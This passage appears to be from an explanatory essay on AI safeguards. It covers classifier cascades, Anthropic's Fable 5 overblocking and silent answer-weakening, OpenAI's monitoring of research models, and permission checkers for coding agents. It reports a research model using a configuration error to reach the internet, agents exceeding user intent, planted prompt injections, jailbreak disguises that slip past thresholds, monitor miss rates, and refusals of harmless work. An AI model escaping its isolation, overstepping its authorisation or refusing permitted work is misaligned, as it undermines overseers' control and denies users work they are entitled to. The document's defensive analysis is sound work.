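Kumar and colleagues conclude that every gain in safety, usefulness or speed means a loss in at least one of the others. Their own results don't support such a strong claim. GPT-4o with simple instructions beat Llama Guard on both test sets at a similar speed. Mistral Large did worse on both sets when made to reason first than with detailed instructions alone, and took about five times as long. An operator who only moves the threshold of an existing classifier has to trade misses against false alarms, but a better classifier can reduce both.

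### A cheap check before an expensive one

A cascade runs a cheap check on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better, costlier one. If the first check costs a fraction c of the second and passes on a share e of the traffic, the total cost, compared with running the second check on everything, is

cost = c + e

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first check used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10 percent of exchanges. The cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second check on every exchange. The first check accounts for 77 percent of that total, the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Halving the share of exchanges passed on would lower the total only to 0.38, while halving the first check's compute would lower it to 0.27.

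Replacing the first classifier with a linear probe was therefore a sensible next step, because a probe uses almost no compute. In the final system the probe passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic, so total compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055. This is roughly the eightfold saving that the researchers report.

The first cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but a factor of three came from a newer, better optimised second classifier. The cascade itself therefore saved a factor of about 1.8, less than the 2.3 given by the formula. The published compute figures are approximate, which may explain the difference.

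The first check can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything. Refusing 5.5 percent of all exchanges would ruin a chat service, but the second check clears more than 99 percent of what it receives. Its task is also easier than that of a classifier that reads everything, because harmful exchanges make up a larger share of what it reads. If the probe passed on 550,000 of the invented service's 10 million exchanges, including 98 of the 100 harmful ones, that share would rise from one in 100,000 to about one in 5,600.

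The disadvantage is that a harmful exchange must get past the first check's threshold before the second check can catch it. Recall therefore multiplies:

total recall = r₁ × r₂

where r₂ is the second check's recall on the harmful exchanges that reach it. If the first check passes on 98 percent of them and the second flags 95 percent of those, total recall is 93 percent. If the first passes on only 80 percent, the total is 76 percent, and even a perfect second check could not raise it above 80. The harmful exchanges that the first check misses are lost.

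The usual advice to combine checks that miss different attacks applies when either check can block an exchange. In a cascade, both must flag it, so fewer attacks get through if the checks miss the same ones. Anthropic's probe and its Haiku-based classifier tend to miss different attacks, which helps when the system averages their scores but hurts when the probe alone decides which exchanges reach the classifier. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low enough to limit the number of attacks it misses.

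The final system uses the probe twice. For exchanges that it passes on, the final score is

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the system flags any exchange whose combined score z is above 2. An exchange with a probe score of 1 and a classifier score of 4 has a z of 2.35, so the system flags it. If the classifier score were 2.5 instead, z would be about 1.68 and the exchange would pass, although the classifier alone would have flagged it at the same threshold.

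In the earlier cascade, the researchers set the first threshold to catch the vast majority of attacks in their own test data. This helps the first check catch familiar attacks, but a new kind of attack could score low on it and never reach the better check. Human testers found serious weaknesses in the cascade at almost exactly the same rate per attempt as in the single exchange classifier. This suggests that the first check missed few attacks, but the two rates are based on only five and two weaknesses.

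According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, but its first check identifies the topic, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak. A topic is probably easier to recognise than a jailbreak. But on a service for biologists, a topic check would send nearly everything to the second stage and save little computation.

### What the newer classifiers cost

According to Anthropic, the first Constitutional Classifiers increased computation by 23.7 percent and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, while the new system adds roughly 1 percent to computation and flags 0.05 percent of traffic. The figures for all the systems, with the first generation's computation set at 100, allow a closer comparison.

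| System | Computation | Real traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First generation, tested again | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large, and the sources' figures are consistent, since 3.5 percent of 23.7 is about 0.8, close to the estimate of 1 percent. That estimate is for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a large model. The same checks would be a larger share of the computation for a smaller model.

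The improvement in refusals is much smaller on a like-for-like basis. When Anthropic retested its version of the first design, that version refused 0.073 percent of traffic, so most of the drop from 0.38 to 0.05 percent does not come from the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe. The final system flagged slightly more than the cascade without a probe, though on different traffic. The 0.05 percent figure comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the classifiers scored real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded their decisions without enforcing them.

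### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

Those classifiers screen only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, Anthropic extended the coverage to cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry, and deliberately accepted more false positives. Another classifier screened for distillation, the practice of collecting a model's answers to train a competitor. Flagged requests went to the older Opus 4.8.

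Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls deliberate overblocking a "safety margin". The company sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless so that they are less likely to miss harmful ones. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifiers also block ambiguous requests, such as one to find vulnerabilities in a program, which could come from a defender or an attacker.

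A margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a request for an attack tool scores 0.9 and a disguise lowers the score to 0.6. The disguised request gets past a threshold of 0.7 but not one of 0.5. A disguise that lowered the score to 0.2 would get past both. Anthropic judged that the jailbreaks known by the end of June had unlocked only requests inside the margin or ambiguous ones. The US government evidently considered one of them more serious when it imposed export controls.

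Complaints began almost immediately. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported for The Register on 10 June that customers could not get answers to harmless questions. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) quoted Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM's security group X-Force, as saying the model rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) showed basic questions about cancer going to the weaker model. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that his routine incident-response work also went to the weaker model.

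Anthropic said that fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved a fallback. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so the share of sessions with a false positive must be lower. The figure is still compatible with the complaints, because an average over all users can hide a high error rate among the specialists who suffer most of the errors. If 3 percent of sessions were security work and all of them had a fallback, along with 1 percent of the rest, the total would be only about 4 percent.

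The classifier that Anthropic added after the June bypass also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. A comparison from September suggests how much such safeguards can hinder programmers. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The software blogger paddo notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks did not involve cybersecurity.

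Long tasks make even a low false positive rate noticeable. If an agent needs 300 exchanges to finish a task and each harmless one has a 0.05 percent chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one interruption is about 14 percent. If the chance per exchange is 0.38 percent, it rises to about 68 percent. These figures are only a rough guide because real flags tend to cluster in particular tasks, but they show why a false positive rate that is acceptable for a chatbot may be too high for an agent.

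According to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'*, the company said its changes for Fable 5.1 reduced false positives from the cybersecurity safeguards by 60 percent. The system card confirms that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but adds that its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

In the system card, Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Anthropic does intend to block harmless requests inside the safety margin, so these may not count, although the company called such blocks false positives in June. Suppose Fable 5 blocked 1,000 harmless requests a day, 500 of them inside the margin. If a 60 percent reduction applied only to the other 500, 700 would still be blocked, and users would see an improvement of only 30 percent. The distinction matters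 more for Fable 5.1, because Anthropic says it chose a wider margin for that model in response to its better cybersecurity skills.

### Refusals, fallbacks and silent limits

Operators can set a lower threshold if a false alarm does little damage. A refusal leaves the user without an answer, while a fallback to another model still provides one, often a good one. A fallback therefore means a higher value of m in the threshold rule. Anthropic argued at launch that a fallback was a "far better experience than an outright refusal". Only some blocks switch the conversation to another model, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

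A fallback is safe only if the weaker model can't do the damage the operator fears from the stronger one. This condition is more likely to hold for advanced cyberattacks than for medical advice at the running shop, where a small model can recommend a wrong dose as easily as a large one. The weaker model may also be easier to manipulate. paddo reports that in Anthropic's attack tests on the 5.1 models, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. An operator therefore has to test the fallback as carefully as the main model, especially if it can act for the user.

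Fable 5 at first also had a safeguard that users could not see. On 10 June, Fortune (2026) reported that the model would still answer some requests about AI development, but with measures to limit its effectiveness. Anthropic's system card disclosed this and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Cybersecurity and biology requests, by contrast, led to a visible switch of model. Fortune reported the next day that Anthropic had moved to make its restrictions more transparent after criticism from AI researchers and others.

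Weakening answers without telling users denies attackers feedback, as silence does with self-assessment, but it makes each false positive more harmful. A researcher who sees a refusal can rephrase the question or use another tool, while one who receives a deliberately weakened answer may believe it and build on it. Users also can't report errors they don't know about, so the operator loses a source of corrections. If the hypothetical service weakened 0.03 percent of its answers, that would be 3,000 in 10 million exchanges, and nobody outside the company could tell how many were mistakes.

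### Human review, account bans and vetted access

A person can often judge a flagged conversation better than a classifier, but human review is slow and expensive. At three minutes each, the invented service's 5,000 false alarms would take 250 hours to review, and 38,000 would take 1,900 hours. Review also requires the operator to keep conversations. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic introduced a rule to retain all traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. It said it would use the data only for safety, which includes finding false positives, and would log every time a person viewed it. ITPro reports that Anthropic has since announced a system that lets enterprise customers keep this data in cloud infrastructure they control.

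Flags are far more informative when counted across an account than when judged one exchange at a time, provided the errors are random. Suppose a customer has 200 harmless exchanges and each has an independent 0.05 percent chance of being flagged. The chance of three or more flags is about one in 6,500, while someone who sends ten harmful requests to a classifier with 95 percent recall will almost certainly reach three. But false positives are not independent, and counting flags works badly when the errors are systematic. If the classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of a toxicologist's questions, 200 questions will produce about ten flags, and the account will look worse than many genuine cases of misuse.

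A ban is much harder to undo than a refusal. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a system for GPT-5 that uses identifiers for individual users of another company's product. When OpenAI finds a violation with high confidence, it can block the identifier from all future GPT-5 requests, and it has no way to unblock an individual one. After repeated violations, it can withdraw the whole organisation's access. Such severe responses need a much higher threshold than a fallback does, and OpenAI's requirement of high confidence reflects that. A banned user can still easily evade the block if the other company lets them open a new account, and OpenAI asks its customers to prevent this.

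Vetted access instead removes restrictions for people whose identity and purpose the company has checked. For biology, Anthropic planned to give selected researchers Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Vetting lowers the share of harmful exchanges (h in the precision formula) among the people it admits. It disadvantages people who can't easily prove their purpose, such as students and independent researchers, and creates work for the staff who must assess the applications.

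GovAI's August 2026 survey of current practice, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, treated monitoring and access control as the two main safeguards that developers apply when they deploy a model. The two safeguards work best together because monitoring can reveal when someone with vetted access misuses the model.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic combine their controls

Anthropic's published safeguards for Fable focus on what users might do with the finished model. They combine trained refusals, classifiers, fallbacks, vetted access and later analysis of stored conversations.

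On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described four measures: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it from other systems, blocking dangerous requests and monitoring what it does. OpenAI applies them from the research stage onwards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use it outside research, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and monitors everything its most capable ones do. If one reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work.

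These controls are meant to catch a model that does something nobody asked for, which is a different danger from a user's harmful question. OpenAI strengthened them after an incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, a research model's isolation failed when the model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors caught this, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

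OpenAI's monitoring is also a form of cascade. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, classifiers identify suspicious activity and pass it to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, tool use and actions. A separate system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. This is faster than human review, but software can send many requests in that time. Output also stops if this system becomes unavailable, so the most capable research models don't keep running without it.

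The two descriptions cover different parts of each company's work, so they don't show that one company is more careful than the other. They do suggest different responses to the same flag. A chat user can usually make do with a weaker model, but it is safer to stop an agent that has begun to act outside its instructions, because switching models does nothing about the actions it has already taken.

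### Training the guarded model to avoid close calls

Classifiers make many of their errors on texts that score close to the threshold, where a small change in wording can reverse the decision. A developer can train the guarded model to write fewer such texts instead of improving the classifier. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2026) call their version of this idea Boundary Guidance.

They argue that a common kind of training makes the problem worse. If a developer rewards a model for getting its answers past a filter, the training doesn't push the answers' scores any lower than just below the threshold. The model may learn to write answers that the classifier barely accepts, some of them harmful.

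In their theoretical argument, t is an answer's score and τ is the threshold. They assume that as t rises, blocking the answer never becomes less worthwhile and showing it never becomes more worthwhile. If the operator has chosen the best threshold, blocking and showing are equally good at τ. Below τ, where the system shows answers, showing is at least as good as it is at τ. Above τ, where it blocks them, the same is true of blocking. The whole system's value is therefore lowest at τ, and it stays level or improves as scores move away from τ in either direction.

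The training reward follows from this:

R = u + |t − 0.5|

Here u is a separate model's rating of how helpful the answer is, and 0.5 is the threshold. An answer that scores 0.45 gets only 0.05 from the second term, while one that scores 0.05 gets 0.45. An answer that scores 0.95 also gets 0.45, so the method rewards an obviously harmful answer as much as an obviously safe one. It does this because the filter will easily catch the harmful answer, which is reasonable only if the filter is always running. Anyone who obtained the model without the filter might get worse answers than before the training.

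Ball and Haupt trained four open models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 then rated the harmfulness and helpfulness of what the user would see. Harmfulness fell for all four models, for example from 0.19 to 0.04 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Helpfulness rose slightly for three models, but only two of the increases were statistically significant. It fell slightly for the largest model, but that change was not statistically significant.

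These results are promising, but they don't show how much the distance from the threshold contributed, because the main comparison is with the same models before training. When Ball and Haupt compared their method with training on helpfulness ratings alone, the results were mixed. A version that used only the distance term did at least as well as helpfulness training, which is better evidence that the distance helps, but it made the smallest model refuse almost everything.

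The quality of the filter also matters. When two smaller classifiers replaced Llama Guard 2, harmfulness still fell, but so did helpfulness, in one case from 2.99 to 2.10. Another experiment rewarded the model for more clearly harmful answers to unsafe prompts, on the theory that the filter would catch them. Harmfulness rose in three of the four models because the filter missed some of these answers.

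Boundary Guidance can also hide a classifier's worst errors. A harmful answer that the classifier confidently scores as safe is far from the threshold, so the training rewards it. Ball and Haupt acknowledge this risk, and they leave open what happens when a developer trains with one classifier and deploys another. Anthropic replaced or retrained classifiers for Fable 5 several times within a few months. A model trained with the first classifier might produce answers that the next one classifies less reliably.

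## Rules enforced by ordinary program code

A rule in ordinary code applies conditions that somebody wrote down, instead of learning from examples as a classifier or a probe does, and it gives the same verdict whenever those conditions are the same. The running shop's 100-dollar limit on refunds is such a rule. Developers can use these rules to control which tokens a model writes, how a conversation proceeds and what an agent does. However, ordinary code can't evaluate many of the conditions that matter, such as whether a customer is asking for medical advice.

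### Removing tokens before the model can choose them

Suppose the shop's chatbot makes refunds by writing a command to the payment software, which consists of the word "refund" and an amount. The payment software can't process "refund about forty". Constrained decoding prevents such commands. The developer writes a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted string. At each step, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted string, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest:

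q_i = m_i p_i / Σ_j m_j p_j

Here p_i is the model's probability for token i, and m_i is 1 if the grammar permits the token at that point and 0 if it doesn't. If only four tokens could follow "refund", the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Model's probability | Permitted | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| about | 0.45 | no | 0 |
| 40 | 0.30 | yes | 0.75 |
| the | 0.15 | no | 0 |
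| 400 | 0.10 | yes | 0.25 |

The permitted tokens have a total probability of 0.40, so the software divides each one's probability by 0.40. It gives every other token a probability of exactly zero, which softmax never does. Every finished command therefore has the right form, however the customer words the request.

The guarantee doesn't cover the command's meaning. If the customer paid 40 dollars, rescaling has raised the chance of a wrong refund from 10 to 25 percent, because the grammar accepts any number, including 400. A stricter grammar could exclude amounts above 100, but a fixed grammar doesn't include the price this customer paid.

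*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) describes the same gap in programming. Grammars run efficiently and work with any language model, but they can't express whether a program is type-safe, which means, for example, that it never tries to multiply a name by a number. They also don't stop a model from calling a function that doesn't exist. The gap is wider in conversation, because a grammar of English permits dangerous instructions as well as harmless ones.

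### Filters that a language model writes

Kim and colleagues start from the mistakes a particular model makes. Their method, PALLA, produces prefix filters, which are small programs that read an unfinished text and decide whether to reject it.

The guarded model writes a batch of answers, and a checker such as a compiler sorts them into valid and invalid ones. PALLA groups the invalid answers by type of error and gives each group, along with some valid answers, to a stronger language model, GPT-5.4-mini, which proposes filters. PALLA keeps a filter only if it catches some of the invalid answers and rejects almost none of the valid ones. If a filter fails this test, GPT-5.4-mini receives the reason and can try again a limited number of times. When the filters are in use, the software stops an answer as soon as any filter rejects it, rules out that opening text and starts again.

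Kim and colleagues require only that the guarded model, given typical prompts, has a probability below some small ε of writing a valid answer that the filter would reject. The filter doesn't have to be right about every possible text, so it can be very simple. One such filter rejects any molecule whose description already contains three carbonyl groups, and it stopped a quarter of one model's invalid attempts.

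The researchers tested five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In one case, the share of TypeScript programs that compiled rose from 16 to 70 percent after three rounds of learning. The smallest model also solved 29 of 50 programming problems within ten attempts, up from 16, so it was not just writing trivial programs that compile. In the task closest to a safety control, models had to summarise workplace conversations without revealing private data. The filters caught 95 percent of the smallest model's leaking summaries, but only 56 percent of those from Gemma, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google.

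Restarting answers takes extra computation. Three of the four tasks needed between 27 and 61 percent more tokens on average, but the smallest model needed about ten times as many for TypeScript. The method also learns little when a model seldom makes mistakes. Gemma's TypeScript already compiled 95 percent of the time, and the filters didn't noticeably improve it.

A prefix filter always gives the same result for the same text, but the evidence that its results are correct comes from a sample. For one programming language, the researchers used 50 answers per round. If 30 of these were valid and a filter rejected none of them, its true rate of wrong rejections could still plausibly be nearly 10 percent. A filter that works well for one model can also be useless for another. One filter rejects every answer that starts with white space, which works for the smallest model because such answers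 are almost always empty. Gemma often puts blank lines before a valid program, so the filter rejects most of its answers.

### Dialogue rules and the classifier inside them

Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails can check single prompts and answers, and it also lets developers write rules for whole conversations. The shop's developer could define a kind of message called "ask medical advice", give a few example questions, and add a rule that makes the chatbot answer such messages with a fixed sentence about seeing a pharmacist.

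When a customer writes, the software finds the stored examples closest in meaning to the message and gives them to a language model, which classifies the message. Ordinary code then looks up the rule for that class and carries out the next step. If no rule applies, the language model chooses the next step.

The code applies the rule exactly, but a trained model determines when the rule runs. If the rule is that a chatbot gives a fixed answer to medical questions, and the model recognises 92 out of 100 such questions, the rule never runs for the other eight. The system's miss rate is therefore the same as the model's, and a better rule would not reduce it.

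The fixed part still has some value because the shop's lawyer can approve the sentence about the pharmacist once, knowing that the chatbot won't improvise a different one. Code can also check some conditions without a trained model, such as whether the customer has logged in or whether an order number exists in the database. A rule that uses only conditions like these avoids the classifier's errors.

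### Permission lists and limits on where data may go

An agent's actions are easier to check than its conversation because it acts by calling tools, and code can read each call's name and arguments. The simplest control is a list of permitted tools. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is often too coarse. In one test task, a user asks a banking agent to read a landlord's notice and update a standing rent payment. An attacker has planted an instruction in the notice to redirect a different payment to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a list of tool names has to permit both or neither.

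A rule about a tool call's arguments can separate allowed actions from forbidden ones. For example, it might let the agent change the amount of the rent payment, but not its recipient or any other payment. Somebody has to write such a rule for each task or have software derive it from the user's request.

*Ajar* measures how much unnecessary permission a control leaves open by offering it calls that the task doesn't need. Calls are weighted from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. Given one call at each extreme, a control that allows only the harmless read leaks 1/28, or about 4 percent, while one that allows only the irreversible action leaks 96 percent. Two of the five controls tested leaked almost equally, yet agents completed 37 percentage points more of the harmless tasks under the slightly tighter one. Tight permissions therefore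 don't have to make an agent less useful, although one control was tight partly because it refused calls that the user's task allowed.

Developers can also restrict where data can be sent. The shop's software could label each customer's address "delivery company only" and block any call that would send labelled data elsewhere. This works well while the address stays in a database field. Once the language model has read the address, anything it writes might contain it, perhaps in other words. A strict system must therefore treat all the model's later output as labelled, which blocks many harmless emails. A more lenient system may leak the address.

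A cruder limit is a sandbox, a closed environment for running an agent's commands. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate layers in Codex, the company's programming agent. The sandbox determines where Codex can write files and whether it can reach the network, and the approval policy determines when it has to ask before crossing those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.

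### Classifiers that approve or stop an action

Programming agents used to ask their users before every risky step, but the users soon stopped paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people accepted 93 percent of the requests from its agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, a classifier approves requests instead of the user. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

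In auto mode, ordinary code approves the easy cases, which are edits inside the project folder and tools on a fixed list that can't change anything, such as file searches. All other actions go to a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve the action, or the results of earlier calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. The model first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons in writing only about the actions it flagged.

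Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The classifier also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. The quick step alone would have missed only 6.6 percent of the 52 real cases but blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

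A classifier with these errors can still stop more dangerous commands than a distracted person. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. They stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode stopped 89 percent. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the gap may be smaller in practice. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

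OpenAI's reviewing model for Codex caught 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped. Trębacz and colleagues say they don't expect this kind of system to provide deterministic guarantees. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing model can approve a single action but can't widen the sandbox's limits.

An outside test produced much worse figures. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 128 maintenance tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Of the actions that fell outside the permitted scope, Claude Code's approval checker let through 54 percent, Codex's 93 percent and Qwen Code's 80 percent. A stronger checking model didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. It seemed to help Claude Code, but only because the model refused to give a verdict, which the software treats as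 a block.

The main cause was that the users' requests were incomplete. One request was to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose files. The answer key permitted only the user's own, but the checker had no way to know that. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added one sentence to each request that stated the permitted scope, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

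| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False positives, original request | False positives, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the high miss rates don't measure how often these products fail in everyday use. The improvement is more informative because both kinds of error fell, and moving a threshold can't reduce both.

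Simple code could have prevented some of the remaining errors. Codex's checker rates how well the request authorises an action and how risky the action is, then decides whether to allow it. In one run it gave 30 forbidden actions a low authorisation rating and a medium risk rating, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. A line of code that blocked every action with a low authorisation rating would have cut the misses in that run from 26 to 7 percent. It might also have blocked some legitimate actions, so a developer would need to test it on legitimate actions first.

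Classifiers can also fail on actions if they weren't trained on them. In *Parallax* (2026), a classifier trained to recognise malicious instructions in text wrongly blocked 14 of 50 legitimate agent actions, while hand-written heuristics blocked none. Heuristics that never block anything would do equally well on this measure, so the result is stronger evidence about the classifier than about the heuristics.

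### Predicting when no safe way out remains

All these checks judge one action at a time, and most of them can only allow or block it. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that this is not enough for an agent. A series of harmless-looking actions can lead to a situation in which every remaining option is bad, and blocking an action can itself cause harm, as when a car stops steering as it approaches an obstacle and hits it.

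Their guardrail borrows from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. The developer defines failure by its outcome, such as a collision or an overspent budget, and a function ℓ that measures how far a situation s is from failure. The value of the agent's current position z is the best margin it can still guarantee:

V(z) = max_π min_t ℓ(s_t)

Here π is a strategy for choosing all future actions, and min_t takes the value at the moment when that strategy comes closest to failure. If V is negative, no strategy can avoid failure. Q(z, a) is the same quantity if the agent takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The guardrail allows an action if Q is positive and otherwise replaces it with the action with the highest Q.

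One of their shopping examples shows what this adds. A cart holds seven items that cost $469.89 in total, and the agent has to bring the total to $50 or less by removing at most five items before checkout. The unguarded agent removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal lowered the total, so a check on single steps would have approved all three. But after the third, the two cheapest items left cost $34.00 and $16.99, or $50.99 together, so the agent could no longer succeed, and it ended up $68.98 over budget. Success would still have been possible if it had kept the $14.47 item and removed a more expensive one.

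Ordinary code could solve this puzzle exactly, since there are only 21 ways to remove five of seven items. Most situations have far too many possible futures for that, so the researchers used trial and error in a simulator to train a small language model, ReGuard, to estimate Q from text descriptions. A fixed rule chooses between the agent's action and the safe one, but it relies on ReGuard's estimate.

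In the driving experiment, a simulated car moves at constant speed and a model chooses whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. Pandya and colleagues report these results in the 2026 conference version of the paper:

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with exact position data | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, text descriptions only | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's safety verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
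| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the version with exact data. The comparison with GPT-5 is less meaningful, because GPT-5 had no training for the task and hardly any time to reason. In a separate test, ReGuard also improved the success rate of all three Llama models it guarded. A monitor that could only stop the car had the lowest failure rate in that test, but no more cars reached the goal than with the unguarded models.

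ReGuard's main weakness is that it overestimates its ability to recover. It flagged as unsafe only 56 percent of the actions after which its own safe strategy failed. In the shopping experiment, which was too small to show much, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget, the same as GPT-4o, while untrained Llama models kept four or five. The method also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which developers have for driving but not for most of an office agent's tasks.

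### Having models write procedures instead of making decisions

Rivelli (2025), in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, takes the preference for fixed rules much further. Hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants use checklists because people get tired and forget things, so Rivelli finds it paradoxical to put language models, which work by probability, in charge of critical systems. He proposes that advanced models write deterministic procedures instead. People would decide whether to adopt each procedure, and ordinary computers, or staff who follow the steps strictly, would carry it out. The code should consist of modules that engineers can test separately, with comments that explain the reasoning, and engineers should keep monitoring the code in use.

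In the shop, a model would write a refund program once instead of deciding each refund itself. Staff could test the program on old cases before using it, and customers could not get an exception by arguing. PALLA already works this way on a small scale, since a language model writes the filters and ordinary code applies them.

Rivelli proposes making model-written code reliable through testing, human review and, for critical parts, formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. But such a proof doesn't show that the specification is what people wanted, and writing the specification is often the hard part. PALLA could test its filters because a compiler already determined which programs were valid, whereas the shop has no equivalent check for medical advice.

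Yang and colleagues' experiment supports both sides. Their scope sentences came from eight fixed rules about owners, environments and software components. Together with the original requests, these rules gave the correct label in all 389 cases checked. A program that looked up each object's owner, environment and component could have applied the rules without error. The language models, given the same rules, missed between 8 and 26 percent of forbidden actions. This is good evidence for Rivelli's view that code should apply a rule once it is explicit. However, the researchers took the rules from the answer key. Real users had left them out, so a model asked to write a procedure from the original requests would have had to guess the rules or ask. Yang and colleagues recommend asking, but they didn't measure how often an agent would need to interrupt its user.

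Some rules stay vague even after people have thought about them. Rivelli accepts that deterministic procedures may not be able to manage economies or the climate, and suggests combining such procedures with trained models under human supervision. Similarly, if a shop accepts returns of unworn shoes within 30 days, code can check the date and the price, but a person or an image classifier has to judge whether the shoes are unworn.

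The objection therefore limits Rivelli's proposal but does not defeat it. Writing a rule as code forces people to settle questions that a language model would answer differently from case to case. It also makes mistakes consistent. If the refund program counts the 30 days from the order instead of the delivery, it will wrongly refuse every customer who asks for a refund within 30 days of delivery but more than 30 days after ordering. But the staff can find all of those customers in the records and correct the program by changing one line.

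## Whether a classifier works on cases it was not built for

Staff can read a rule in code and work out what it will do with a new case, but they can't do this with a trained classifier. To find out how it treats a new kind of message, they have to test it on examples, and most of the examples they have are old. The running shop tested its classifier on 1,000 past exchanges and counted five misses and 19 false positives, an error rate of 2.4 percent. Whether that rate holds next year depends on how the messages change.

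### From one distribution of texts to another

Let P be the distribution of texts on which developers train and test a classifier, and Q the distribution it meets in use. Each gives every possible text x a probability. If e(x) is 1 when the classifier gets x wrong and 0 when it gets x right, its error rates are

err_P = Σ_x P(x) e(x) and err_Q = Σ_x Q(x) e(x)

A test estimates err_P, but users experience err_Q. If every text has the same correct label in both distributions, then

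err_Q ≤ err_P + d(P, Q), where d(P, Q) = ½ Σ_x |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance d is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no texts. The bound allows for the worst case, in which the classifier misclassifies every text that has become more common.

Suppose 10 of the shop's 1,000 exchanges were about food supplements, and the classifier got five of them wrong. The shop then starts selling supplements, and they come up in 20 percent of exchanges. If nothing else changes, d is 0.19 and the error rate can't exceed 21.4 percent. If the classifier still gets half of the supplement exchanges wrong, its error rate will be about 11.5 percent, nearly five times its error rate on the test.

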